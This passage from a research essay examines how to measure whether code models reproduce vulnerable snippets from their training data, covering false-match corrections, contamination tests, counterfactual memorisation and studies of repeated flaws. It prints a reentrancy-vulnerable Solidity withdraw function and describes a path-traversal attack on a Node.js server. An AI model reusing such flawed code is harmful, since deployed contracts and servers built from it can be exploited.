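The formula gives (0.7975 − 0.5) ÷ (60 − 0.5) = 0.005, or 0.5%, which is the true rate, but it needs accurate inputs. If the researcher assumed a false-match rate of 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the estimate would fall to 0.33%. If they assumed 0.4%, it would rise to 0.67%. An error of one output in 1,000 therefore changes the estimate by a third. If the assumed rate were higher than 0.80%, the formula would give a negative number, which usually means that the researcher can't distinguish the true rate from zero with the available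 data.

An error in recall has a smaller effect in this example. Assuming a recall of 40% gives an estimate of 0.75%, and assuming 80% gives 0.37%. Both estimates are wrong by a fair amount, but neither error would reduce a real effect to zero.

To estimate recall, the researcher can insert known snippets, edited the way models edit them, into unrelated model-written contracts and count how many CCD finds. Realistic edits are difficult to choose, and the result depends on them. Recall would be close to 100% if the edits only renamed variables and almost zero if they restructured the code. The best guide would be a set of reproductions that people had found without CCD, for example by reading outputs that score well below its threshold. The honeypot figure of 26% can't replace this test because it probably counts pairs that use the same trick but don't share text.

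To measure the false-match rate, the researcher needs either snippets that the model can't have memorised, such as those posted after its training data ends, or a comparison model that never saw the reference set. Newer snippets have to resemble the old ones in length, subject and Solidity version, and the researcher has to keep the prompting and matching the same. Measuring a false-match rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 20,000 control outputs.

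New posts can contain old code, so a control match that looks false may be real. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues had this problem with Wikipedia, where only one of their 5,000 control passages produced an exact 50-token match, and its text turned out to have been in the training data. Such errors inflate the false-match rate and make the corrected estimate too low, so they are less worrying for anyone who wants to avoid exaggerating how often a model reproduces snippets.

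Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues use a simpler correction that leaves out recall and subtracts the false-positive rate from the observed rate. In the invented case this gives 0.30%, roughly the share of outputs in which CCD caught a real copy. A researcher who has good controls but no convincing estimate of recall can reasonably report this as a lower figure, then use the fuller formula with the lowest and highest plausible recall to give a range.

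The correction applies to the output rate. To correct the traced share, the researcher has to measure recall and the false-match rate among insecure outputs. False matches may be more likely among these outputs because code with the same flaw tends to look similar. CCC's errors also change the denominator, and the researcher can't correct for them using CCD's error rates.

### Thousands of comparisons per output

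A low error rate for each comparison can still produce many false matches, because CCD compares every output with 4,596 snippets. If each comparison has an independent chance q of a false match, the chance that an output has at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^4,596.

| False matches per comparison | Outputs with at least one false match |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.46% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.046% |

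An error rate of one in a million is therefore enough to produce almost all of the false-match rate in the invented case. The comparisons aren't independent, since many snippets resemble each other and one ordinary token contract may match dozens of them. At the same average error rate, this clustering means fewer affected outputs with more false matches each, which is another reason to count outputs rather than pairs.

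CCD matched 26,565 of the 323,328 deployed contracts, about 8%, with vulnerable snippets older than the contract. Some of those matches are real copies, but the result suggests a model that had learned to write typical Ethereum contracts, without memorising any of the snippets, might still match them at a rate of several percent.

Comparing each output only with the snippet behind its prompt avoids most of these comparisons, but the prompt asks for code that does the same job, so a chance match is much more likely than with a random snippet. Suppose that, for every snippet, a model that has memorised nothing writes something close enough to match in one output out of 1,000. With 300 outputs per snippet, each snippet has a 26% chance of at least one match, so the snippet rate would be 26%. The control snippets therefore need the same number of outputs, and it is better to compare how often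 the model reproduces each snippet than to record only whether it ever did.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues offer a way to make this comparison for a single text. The researcher calculates the extraction probability of the snippet and of N similar control texts. If K controls have a probability at least as high as the snippet's, the p-value is (K + 1) ÷ (N + 1). A small p-value is evidence that the model memorised the snippet, since almost none of the controls were as likely to be extracted. With 999 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

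The error rate applies to each snippet separately. Testing all 4,596 snippets and accepting every p-value at or below 0.001 would produce about five false claims of memorisation on average, even if the model had memorised none of them. Five false claims are acceptable among 200 flagged snippets, but not among six. Identifying individual snippets as memorised requires a stricter threshold, and many more controls to support it.

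Very short snippets cause a disproportionate share of false matches. If one of the single-line snippets in the reference set matched 1% of unrelated outputs, and each of the other 4,595 snippets matched one in a million, that one snippet would add more than twice as many false matches as all the others combined. No correction can make such a snippet useful, because a real copy of it would look the same as a coincidental match.

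Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues' experiment with OLMo 2 32B clearly shows the effect of length. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and 5,000 newer ones, and checked whether greedy decoding produced the exact continuation.

| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate from newer passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
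| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The false-positive rate is about a quarter of the apparent memorisation rate with ten tokens and about a twentieth with 50, where the false positives all come from the one contaminated control. The raw rate is ten times higher for short texts, but much of the increase comes from predictable text. Code is often more repetitive than Wikipedia, so 50 tokens may not be enough for a Solidity function full of standard checks. Gurioli and colleagues trained their search model on 60-token fragments, following an earlier suggestion about when a match becomes interesting.

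Length alone is still a crude rule, because a standard token contract can run to 50 lines and match hundreds of programs, while a four-line function with a strange constant may be almost unique. It would be better to compare every snippet with a large set of control outputs and remove the snippets that match too often. With 10,000 control outputs, there would be 46 million comparisons, so an error rate of one in a million would produce about 46 false matches, and the researcher could see which snippets caused them. Gurioli and colleagues do something similar with Winnowing, ignoring any fingerprint that occurs in more than 0.5% of the documents.

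Removing common snippets can also remove real cases of memorisation, since the code that programmers repeat most is also the code that a model is most likely to memorise. The researcher should therefore list the excluded snippets and set the exclusion rule before looking at the model's results. The researcher also needs a second set of control outputs to measure the final false-match rate. The first set would understate it, because the snippets that happened to produce false matches there have already been removed.

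## Telling memory from independent rediscovery

A model's output can match a vulnerable snippet for three reasons. The model may have memorized the Q&A post, it may have memorized another copy of the same code, such as one in a contract on GitHub, or it may have memorized neither and written what most programmers would write for that task. The first two are both reproduction of training data, but only the first is evidence about Q&A sites.

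A common flaw can fit all three. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) examined path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker read files outside the folder a server is supposed to share. When the researchers asked popular chatbots for this type of server code, 76 of 80 outputs were vulnerable, as were 56 of 80 when the prompt asked for secure code. The researchers conclude that the models learned the insecure pattern. This is plausible because the researchers had found the pattern many times on GitHub, in different styles. But vulnerable code also moves from Stack Overflow to GitHub, so a match with one post would not identify the source.

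### Looking for the snippet in the training data

A model can't have memorised code that it never trained on, so the first step is to look for the snippet in the training data. This requires a model whose developers have published that data. The Pile, a large public collection of text from 2020, includes posts from the Stack Exchange network, which runs both of the Q&A sites that Weiss and colleagues used. The Stack v2 contains public source code in more than 600 languages, including Solidity, but its smallest training version covers only 17 languages, and Solidity isn't one of them. The largest version of StarCoder2, an open code model, was trained on the wider range of languages and on Stack Overflow posts, so it would be a good subject for a first study. However, most of the Solidity snippets came from Ethereum Stack Exchange, a smaller site that the training data may not include.

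With an open collection, the researcher can run CCD on the training data itself and sort the snippets by where copies turn up:

| Copies found in the training data | Possible explanations for a match |
|---|---|
| Only in Q&A posts | Memory of a post, or coincidence |
| Only in other code | Memory of another copy, or coincidence |
| In both | Any of the three |
| In neither | Coincidence, or a copy the search missed |

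If the model reproduces snippets found only in posts more often than similar snippets found nowhere, it probably learned some of them from the posts. There may be few snippets found only in posts, since most of the snippets that matched a contract in the Ethereum study matched at least one older than the post.

An audit of The Stack v2 gives some idea of how much known-vulnerable code models train on. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) searched the version histories of nearly all public open-source projects for later changes to each file in the dataset. They counted a file as vulnerable if the description of a later change mentioned a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability. They found 19,944 such files in the smallest version of the dataset, linked to 6,947 different CVEs.

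That is about one file in 4,400, but the real share of vulnerable files must be much higher, since many flaws never get a CVE number and many fixes don't mention one. The method can also count harmless files as vulnerable, because a programmer may change them while fixing a CVE. We can't use the audit to estimate how many vulnerable snippets were in a model's training data, because a flawed Stack Overflow answer normally has no CVE number and this version of the collection has no Solidity. The audit does show that known flaws survive the cleaning of a training set, but Jahanshahi and Mockus did not test whether models repeat them.

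Their figures on where files come from are more useful here. About 9.8 million of the 87 million files also appeared in other projects, and for 62% of these, the collection listed a project other than the one where the file first appeared. Even a researcher who finds the exact file a model memorised may therefore be looking at a copy. Removing duplicate files doesn't solve this, because if 40 otherwise different contracts contain the same withdrawal function, all 40 can stay in the collection.

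### When the training data is secret

Developers of the strongest models rarely disclose what they trained on, and *Bridging Generation and Training* concludes that this prevents researchers from reliably tracing an output to its source. Researchers can still look for signs that a model has seen a particular project. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) describe a test they designed to find out whether models had trained on the answers to bug-fixing benchmarks. It needs only the model's text output.

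The test takes a piece of code from a project, cuts it off just before a chosen word, and asks the model to continue it many times. The test counts a hit if any continuation supplies the exact word. The code around the word must recur in the project, which gives a model several chances to learn it. The word must also be rare in other projects, and the code before it must give little clue to what the word is.

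Some hits will be lucky guesses. If a model that has never seen the project gets a hit with probability P₀, the chance of at least *k* hits in *n* attempts is:

p = sum of C(n, i) × P₀^i × (1 − P₀)^(n − i) for i from k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* attempts out of *n*. For example, with P₀ at 0.1, five hits in 20 attempts give a p-value of 0.04. BenchChecker also gives more weight to hits on rarer and less predictable words.

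The restrictions on the word reduce false positives. In a test with StarCoder, the complete method never flagged a project missing from the training data. It flagged 49% of the missing projects when the researchers allowed common words, and 32% when they allowed words that could be guessed from the context.

The chance of a lucky guess also depends on the language. BenchChecker worked best with P₀ at about 0.08 for Python and 0.2 for Java. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to Java's more regular structure. Token contracts are also very regular, so a researcher would have to measure P₀ for Solidity separately.

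Researchers can't apply BenchChecker directly to a single post, because a 12-line snippet rarely contains enough recurring code. They could instead pool rare words from thousands of posts to test whether a model was trained on the site as a whole, or run the test on GitHub projects that contain copies of the snippet. A positive result would show only that the model had an opportunity to memorise the snippet.

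### Training a comparison model

To find out whether the model used that opportunity, the researcher would ideally compare it with an otherwise identical model that never trained on the snippet. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define memorisation by how a model's predictions change when a particular document is left out of its training data. They wanted to exclude familiar phrases, public knowledge and standard templates, which most other measures count as memorised because they occur often.

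For a snippet *x*, let s(M, x) be the share of outputs in which model M reproduces it. The researcher trains many models on random selections of the same data, so that some see *x* and others don't. The counterfactual memorisation of *x* is then:

mem(x) = average of s(M, x) over models trained with x − average of s(M, x) over models trained without x

If the snippet is the obvious way to do the task, both averages will be high and their difference will be close to zero, no matter how many matches CCD finds. Each average must cover many models because training is partly random, and two models can differ by chance.

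The result depends on what the researcher leaves out. Suppose a snippet appears in one post and 40 public contracts, and three groups of models give these invented results:

| Training data | Outputs that reproduce the snippet |
|---|---|
| Everything | 6% |
| Everything except the post | 5% |
| Everything except the post and all other copies | 1% |

Models that have never seen the snippet write it 1% of the time. Training on all the copies, in both the post and the contracts, raises the rate to 6%, so most of the matches are reproduced from training data. Deleting only the post would barely reduce the rate, since leaving it out lowers the rate by just one percentage point. The other four points may not all come from the contracts, because the models might have learned some of the same code from the post alone. Testing this would require a fourth group of models, trained with the post but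 without the contracts.

Only a large company could afford to retrain a leading model dozens of times. A cheaper option is to split the snippets at random into two halves and fine-tune one copy of a small open model on each half. Each copy then serves as the control for the snippets it didn't see. Meeus and colleagues also used a comparison model in their work on functional memorisation. This experiment measures how easily a model memorises the snippets during fine-tuning, which may be very different from how a commercial model learned them. The small model may also have seen every snippet in its original training, which would make the difference between the two copies too small.

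Another company's model would be a much less reliable control because it would differ in size, ability and training data, any of which could change how often it matches a snippet.

### Code written after the cutoff

Comparing code from before and after a model's training cutoff requires no extra training. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) used this comparison in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* to check whether coding models had memorised parts of their benchmark, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They gave each model the first 40% of a hunk, a block of changed lines from a developer's patch, and asked for the rest. A continuation counted as near-verbatim if its similarity to the original was at least 0.9. They repeated the test on other code from the same projects, written before and after each model's cutoff.

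| Model | Benchmark hunks reproduced | Rate | Rate for other code from before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 of 407 | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 of 126 | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38 of 270 | 14.1% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 of 406 | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 407 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3 of 407 | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 15.0% to 23.4%, and 27 of its continuations were exact. The GPT, GLM and Kimi models all scored 1.7% or less, about the same as on code written after their cutoffs, so this test gave no evidence that they had memorised the projects.

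Fable 5's rate of near-verbatim continuation was about nine times GPT-6 Astra's. Better models may also be better at guessing, but that doesn't explain this gap, because Fable 5 completed 73% of the benchmark's individual requests and GPT-6 Astra completed 75%. The low rates are harder to interpret, because a developer can train a model not to recite code it has stored. Opus 5 refused about a third of the requests, and its rate covers only the ones it answered.

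The researchers also checked whether the models continued the benchmark code more accurately than other old code from the same projects. For Opus 5.5, the difference within projects was 4.0 percentage points (interval −1.7 to +10.2), which is consistent with no difference. A snippet study needs the same check. If a model continues old Solidity functions from GitHub as accurately as it continues the Q&A snippets, its score on the snippets is no evidence that the posts made a difference.

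Models that could recite the code mostly did not recite it in normal work. Opus 5.5 had continued 27 hunks exactly, but its solutions to the corresponding requests contained on average 20% of the original lines.

### Old code in new projects

Code published after a model's training cutoff can fail as a control because people keep reusing old code. Wu and colleagues ran BenchChecker on 580 projects created between October and December 2023, after the reported cutoffs of three models. It flagged 78 projects for CodeLlama, 82 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and 68 for GPT-4o, or 12% to 14%, which Wu and colleagues report as about 15%. At the significance level they used, chance would account for about 29 projects at most. One project flagged for all three models combined several Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018. In the tool's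 main evaluation, reused code caused 90% of the false detections of projects.

Reuse on this scale could seriously distort the correction for false matches. In the earlier invented example, the true output rate and the false-match rate were both 0.5%. If 13% of the control outputs came from prompts based on old code, and the model reproduced that code 2% of the time, the measured false-match rate would rise to 0.70% and the corrected estimate of the output rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.17%. The real effect could be larger or smaller, since BenchChecker flags whole projects, which may contain only a little reused code.

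New Q&A posts can also be poor controls because a model may have written the code in them. If someone posts a model's answer and the researcher later uses that post as a control for the same model, a match shows only that the model tends to write the same code twice.

Posts made after the training cutoff but before the model's release avoid this problem, though an earlier model from the same company could still have written them. That period is usually short and may contain too few Solidity posts. Model developers don't always publish a cutoff date. When Wu and colleagues couldn't find one for their study of benchmark results, they assumed a date three months before release. Whichever posts the researcher chooses, it makes sense to search older posts, contracts and GitHub projects for each control snippet and discard any that turn up.

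### Comparing a snippet with its repaired twin

New snippets also differ from old ones in subject and style. A repaired version of the same snippet, or patched twin, avoids most of these differences. In the `withdraw` function, for example, the flawed and repaired versions are the same until the balance has been looked up. The researcher can give the model the code up to this point and compare the probabilities of the two possible next statements, sending the ether or setting the balance to zero:

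preference = log P(flawed statement | prompt) − log P(repaired statement | prompt)

A positive number means that the model favours the flaw, which could be because it memorised this function or because it learned a general habit of paying first. To separate the two, the researcher can repeat the test on versions of the function with different names and layout. The preference should weaken if it depends on one memorised text and persist if it comes from a general habit. Nobody seems to have published a patched-twin experiment of this kind on model-written code.

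The comparison has to focus on the place where the two versions differ. In BenchChecker's tests, one patch to astropy, a Python library for astronomy, replaced the value `1` with `right` on a single line. Standard memorisation scores based on token probabilities were almost the same before and after the change. Averaging over many tokens can hide a large difference in one of them. If a model gives the flawed token ten times the probability of the repaired one, and the other 199 tokens are equally likely in both versions, the average log-probability per token differs by ln(10) ÷ 200, or about 0.01, which is too small to notice among ordinary differences between texts.

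A model may also have trained on both versions, especially if a user corrected the post or a developer fixed a copy on GitHub. A model trained to write secure code may favour the repaired version even if it has memorised the flawed one. A preference for the repaired version is therefore weak evidence that the model did not memorise the original.

### Changing the prompt

Memorised text may depend on the exact words that came before it, so a small change to the prompt can sometimes expose it. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested this on eight open code models and 19 benchmarks. If a task started from code, they replaced more and more of the variable names with random ones. If it started from a written description, they used paraphrases that moved further and further from the original. They measured the average performance m at each step and took the largest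 drop from one step to the next:

sensitivity = largest value of m_j − m_(j+1) over all steps j

The hypothesis is that a model relying on memory should suddenly get worse after the change, while one that has learned a general method should cope.

StarCoder provides a partial check on this because its training data is known to have included two of the benchmarks, APPS and CodeContest. Its sensitivity on APPS was about 0.8, well above the other models' scores and its own scores on other code-generation benchmarks. Its CodeContest score didn't stand out similarly, so the test seems to have detected one of the two known cases.

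The most surprising result was for CVEFixes, a public collection of real vulnerabilities and their fixes that researchers often suspect models of having memorised. Sensitivity was below 0.1 for every model, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 on the other security benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns of vulnerability, but they also offer two explanations compatible with memorisation. If the training data contained many copies of the code, a model may still be able to recall it after small changes. Renaming variables may also be too weak a change to disrupt recall.

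The models may also have been mostly guessing when asked to detect vulnerabilities, in which case renaming variables would barely lower their accuracy. High sensitivity to such changes is also ambiguous, because a model that understands the task poorly may fail after a small change without having memorised anything. The CVEFixes test didn't involve writing code, so its low scores are not evidence that models won't reproduce insecure snippets.

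In a snippet study, the researcher could rename the variables in the opening lines of a function and measure how far the match rate falls. The variables in the control snippets need to be renamed too, since strange names can make any function harder to continue. CCD ignores names, so it will still report a match if the model completes the original function using the new ones. This helps find copies but makes the test less sensitive to memory of the exact text.

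The names themselves can be better evidence. Suppose a snippet contains a variable with the odd name `etherPotato`, and the researcher changes it to `amount` everywhere in the prompt. If the model still writes `etherPotato`, it almost certainly saw a copy of the snippet in training. Unusual comments and spelling mistakes can also be evidence. The researcher has to search the raw output for these details, because CCD's fingerprints leave them out. A detail that appears in the post but in none of the known copies elsewhere also links the output to the post rather than to GitHub.

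## What other measurements say about models repeating code and flaws

Researchers have measured how much of a model's output matches existing code, whether secure or not, and how often models repeat flaws that people wrote earlier. Nobody seems to have combined the two by counting copies of vulnerable snippets, but both kinds of study give some idea of what such a count might find.

### How much text models repeat

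Of these studies, *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses the most similar method. It compares the output of CodeParrot, a small, early Python model, with the roughly five million files in its training data. The team collected 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens, prompting the model with only the marker that begins every text. They then used the clone detector Simian to find Type I clones at least six lines long. About 57% of the outputs contained one, and there were 40,125 distinct cloned fragments in total.

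Much of this was not really program code. In a random sample of 381 fragments, which could each belong to several categories, 216 contained licence or copyright text, 129 contained import statements, which load libraries, and only 39 contained a method definition. The researchers also prompted CodeParrot with function headers from files it had not seen, which is closer to how programmers use a model. The share of fragments with some program logic then rose from 63% to 80%.

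CCD would have ignored the licence text, because it deletes comments. It would also have found copies with changed names, which a search for Type I clones misses. Yang and colleagues chose exact matching because a fuzzy match might flag idioms that all programmers use, and they acknowledge that exact matching misses slightly modified copies.

The more often a fragment occurred in the training data, the more often CodeParrot wrote it, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A model is therefore more likely to reproduce a flawed function that appears in dozens of contracts than one that appears in a single post. The number of distinct fragments also depends on how many outputs the researcher collects. It passed eight million when Yang and colleagues generated ten million outputs, although new fragments became rarer towards the end.

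One of the memorised functions the researchers printed looks up a user in a database and is open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an input field. So a code model can reproduce a particular piece of vulnerable code from its training data. The researchers counted only leaked details that a scanner can recognise, and found 914 email addresses, 25 IP addresses and 25 keys. They could also have counted the vulnerable code this model reproduced by comparing the 40,125 fragments with a labelled reference set.

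Two larger models, InCoder and StarCoder, were also checked by searching GitHub for lines from their output. Code that was on GitHub appeared in 81 of 100 outputs from InCoder and 75 of 100 from StarCoder. These were the 100 outputs, out of 20,000, ranked most likely to contain memorised text, so the figures are not rates for ordinary output.

Some current models can reproduce much longer stretches. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, had 13 models rebuild 186 public software projects, each from a written specification and an empty folder, without internet access. Because the original code may have been in the training data, they measured how much of it came back. They took every run of 12 consecutive tokens in the generated code and calculated the share that also occurs in the original project:

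containment = 12-token runs shared with the original ÷ all 12-token runs in the generated code

| Model | Highest containment on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 2 | 1 |
| Eight other models | 11% to 33% | 0 | 0 |

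Every model got the same specifications, so these can't explain the high scores. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 61% of the tasks, nearly as many as Fable 5 with 65%, but its highest containment was 14%. The obvious explanation is memorization of the original code, which fits Cuadron and Gupta's finding that Claude models continued old public code far more faithfully than GPT models did. But not every Claude model had high scores, since Opus 4.6 never exceeded 33% containment.

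Containment is a share of the generated code, not of the original. The models usually wrote much less code than the original projects contain, so a score of 98% doesn't mean a model reproduced 98% of a project.

A low score doesn't rule out copying either, because renaming a variable can lower the score sharply. A 100-token passage contains 89 overlapping runs of 12 tokens. If a model copies the passage but renames a variable that occurs six times, well spread out, each renamed occurrence breaks 12 runs and only 17 survive. Containment falls to 19%, while CCD would still report a perfect match. The eight models with low scores may have reproduced more than their scores indicate.

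Recalling the original code did not reliably help the models complete tasks. On tasks with containment above 50%, the completion rate was 9.6 percentage points higher than on the rest for Opus 5 and 5.3 points higher for Opus 4.8, but 0.6 points lower for Fable 5.

Ding and colleagues did not test whether the generated code was secure, and none of the projects was in Solidity. The projects were fairly well known, with a median of 776 stars on GitHub. A model may have had many more chances to memorise one of them than a 12-line answer on Ethereum Stack Exchange.

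### How often models repeat a known flaw

Other researchers start from a flaw that a developer once made and later fixed, and test whether a model makes it again. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) reports this test on 153 vulnerabilities from public C and C++ projects. For each, the researchers deleted the vulnerable lines and everything after them, then had GitHub's completion tool Copilot continue the file. Copilot wrote the original vulnerable code in about 33% of cases and the developers' fix in about 25%. The other 42% resembled neither version, according to *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023), and could be safe or contain a different flaw.

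The 33% depends on which vulnerabilities Asare and colleagues chose. They took the most recent ones that a developer had fixed with a single edit in one place. They also found that Copilot was more likely to repeat older vulnerabilities, so a sample of older ones would probably have given a higher figure.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also measured textual similarity, which brings it closer to clone detection. The study used 546 bugs, most of them unrelated to security, from open-source Java projects. Seven models, including GPT-4o and StarCoder2, received the code before each faulty line and wrote the next line. The researchers compared that line with the faulty line and the corrected one, averaging two standard measures of how much text they share.

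On average, each model wrote about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones. Of the buggy lines, 44% were identical to the historical bug, rising to 83% for GPT-4o. On average, a model exactly repeated roughly one of every eight bugs tested.

This is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks, because a single line is very short. In Guo and colleagues' example, a program needs to read two shapes, `p1` and `p2`, but the original developer wrote `p1` both times. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. It may have memorised the file or made the mistake independently, and the resulting line would be identical either way. The models also saw all the preceding code, which leaves few plausible ways to write the next line.

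Both experiments resemble the patched-twin comparison because each flaw has a known repaired version. But they count only finished outputs, so they can't show how close a model came to writing the other version. With greedy decoding, a model that gives the flawed line a probability of 51% and the corrected line 49% would look the same as one that gives the flawed line 100%.

### One snippet over 15 years

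The path-traversal study has the best-documented history of a single insecure snippet, a short file server for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. The server joins the path in a request to the name of its own folder. If the request contains `../../etc/passwd`, the `..` parts move up out of the folder, and the server sends a file it should have kept private.

*Eradicating the Unseen* traces the code to a 2010 page on GitHub's snippet-sharing service. One developer commented in 2012 that it was vulnerable. Another said the same in 2014, but someone tested the code and declared it safe, and much the same exchange took place in 2018. The code also appeared in a Mozilla community document in 2015, where it remained vulnerable until 2022, and on Stack Overflow later in 2015. Several programming courses taught it. The researchers found 1,756 projects on GitHub that they could exploit.

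The developers who tested the server probably used a browser or the command-line program curl. Both normally clean up a path before sending it, so the dots never reach the server and the attack seems to fail, but an attacker can turn the cleanup off.

The researchers then asked eight chatbots, ten times each, to write a file server without outside libraries, and 76 of the 80 servers were exploitable. When they asked the same chatbots to secure the code they had just written, 42 were still exploitable, so the chatbots could often write a safe version but didn't by default. When the researchers instead asked for a secure server at the start, 56 were exploitable.

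These labels are much more reliable than CCC's, because the researchers ran each server and attacked it. But they did not compare the text of the 80 servers with the original snippet or its copies. They also say they don't know whether GitHub projects or teaching material influenced the chatbots more. Finding out would require training models with and without each source, and *Bridging Generation and Training* found few studies that change only one property of the training data.

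A text comparison might not have shown whether the code was copied anyway, because any short file server without outside libraries has to call the same few Node.js functions in nearly the same order.

The chatbots in this experiment, which included GPT-3.5, are now out of date, so 76 out of 80 is a poor guide to what current models would do. The snippet would still be a good test case for them, because its history is known and anyone can check for the flaw automatically.

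### Stack Overflow answers and model-written programs

Rashidi's comparison, mentioned earlier, suggests that the flaws in models' programs differ from those in Stack Overflow answers. They should be roughly the same if models mostly copied insecure code from the site. Each sample's security score was the share of recommended practices it contained minus the share of insecure ones. The models averaged 0.40 and the human answers 0.12.

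All 15 Python programs that stored passwords used a strong hashing method, and no model inserted user input directly into a database query, though some of the human answers did. Rashidi attributes the difference partly to age, since many popular answers are older than current security advice and the models have also learned from newer material.

In tasks that involve logging in through another service, 36% of the models' programs contained a secret written directly into the code, while none of the human answers did. Rashidi attributes this to the prompt, which asked for a complete program, so the models filled in a placeholder where a human answer would leave a gap. The programs averaged 50 lines, compared with 14 for the answers. Hamer and colleagues, who also asked for code that would compile, found more hard-coded credentials in ChatGPT's Java snippets (36) than in those from Stack Overflow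 (20).

CCD can't show whether a model made up a password or repeated a real one from its training data, because CCD's fingerprints leave out the contents of text strings.

The human samples are too small to support much more than this. Ten of the 31 tasks had no Stack Overflow answers. Only six answers dealt with storing passwords, so the 17% that used a weak hash was one answer. The task of serving a file by name, where path traversal occurs, had one human answer and 12 model-written programs.

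The text-pattern detectors are also crude. In the file-serving task, 67% of the model-written programs matched the pattern for a safe way of joining paths and 42% matched the pattern for a risky one, so some programs must have matched both. Those programs might join one path safely and another unsafely, or the detector might be wrong. Rashidi warns that matching a secure pattern does not prove that a program is safe.

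A model could still have copied a flawed answer that Rashidi did not collect. But the models' code lacked several flaws that are common on Stack Overflow, which is evidence against the idea that models simply reproduce whatever is there.

### Flaws in model-written Solidity

The 1,033 contracts that Do and colleagues generated are the nearest thing to a sample of what this method would be used on. Their Slither scan produced 1,090 findings, but 868 of these (80%) were of low severity and only 81 were of high severity. The models also rank differently depending on what one counts:

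| Model | Contracts with a finding | Findings per 1,000 lines | High-severity findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.4% | 19.8 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 53.2% | 13.8 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 75% | 8.1 | 16 |

Sonnet has the worst result in the first column and the best in the other two. The length of its contracts helps explain the first two columns, since a longer contract is more likely to have at least one finding but spreads its findings over more lines. Length can't explain why Sonnet had the fewest high-severity findings. The share of insecure contracts that came from copied snippets therefore depends on what counts as insecure. Excluding low-severity findings would shrink the total by four fifths and could multiply the share attributed to copying.

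Some of the flaws may have come from the prompts. The researchers had GPT-4.1 describe what 52 vulnerable contracts do, then had another model turn the descriptions into 34 prompts. One of the original contracts pays refunds to a list of addresses and cancels everything if a single payment fails, so one recipient who refuses payment can block everybody else's refund. The description included an instruction to cancel the transaction if any refund fails. A model that followed it would write the vulnerability because the user had asked for it, even if the model had copied nothing and had no tendency to write such flaws.

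Do and colleagues did not compare the generated contracts with the originals. An easy first experiment would be to run CCD on the generated contracts, with the 52 source contracts as the reference set. The prompts already describe those source contracts, several of which come from well-known public collections, and each has ten rounds of output from three models. The experiment would show how often a model reproduces a particular vulnerable contract from a description alone, but it would provide little evidence about Q&A sites.

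### Why neither rate gives the other

A model can write insecure code very often and hardly ever copy it. Suppose that a share *c* of a model's outputs copy a known vulnerable snippet, that a share *k* of those copies still have the flaw, and that a share *u* of all the other outputs are insecure for some other reason. Then:

insecure rate = c × k + (1 − c) × u

Three invented models show how little the rates constrain each other:

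| | Outputs that copy a vulnerable snippet (*c*) | Copies that keep the flaw (*k*) | Other outputs that are insecure (*u*) | Insecure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 80% | 50% | 50.3% |
| Model B | 60% | 80% | 5% | 50.0% |
| Model C | 60% | 5% | 5% | 5.0% |

A and B would score almost the same on a security scan, although B copies 60 times as often as A. B's code is ten times as likely to be insecure as C's, but a clone search that ignored repairs would give both models the same result.

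The insecure rate limits how many outputs can be copies, since flawed copies can't outnumber insecure outputs. If 2% of outputs are insecure and 80% of copies keep the flaw, at most 2.5% of outputs can be copies. The limit is only useful when the insecure rate is low. With 76 of 80 file servers exploitable, anywhere from none to all 80 could be copies.

Real models are probably more like A than B. Many common flaws are omissions, such as an unchecked path or a contract that ignores a failed payment, and a missing line leaves no text to match. Other flaws are only a few tokens long, such as the name of a weak cipher, and can appear in a program that otherwise resembles nothing in the training data. An output counts as a copy only if it shares most of a function with a known snippet, but one bad line is enough to make it insecure.

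The amount of public code a model reproduces is also a poor guide to how insecure its output is, because most public code isn't a known vulnerable snippet. Claude Fable 5 had the most tasks with high containment in Ding and colleagues' tests. It also wrote working and secure code more often than any other agent in the Last Secure Code Benchmark, although on only about a quarter of the tasks. This is only one model, and the two benchmarks use different tasks, but the result doesn't support the idea that the models that copy the most write the least secure code.

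## Paraphrased and partly adapted code

CCD finds a copy only if enough of the original's tokens remain in the same order. A model can change many tokens without removing a flaw, and it can also remove the flaw by changing very few.

### One function, edited step by step

Suppose someone posted this withdrawal function in 2017:

```solidity
function withdraw() public {
    uint amount = balances[msg.sender];
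    require(amount >= 100);
    require(msg.sender.call.value(amount)());
    balances[msg.sender] = 0;
}
```

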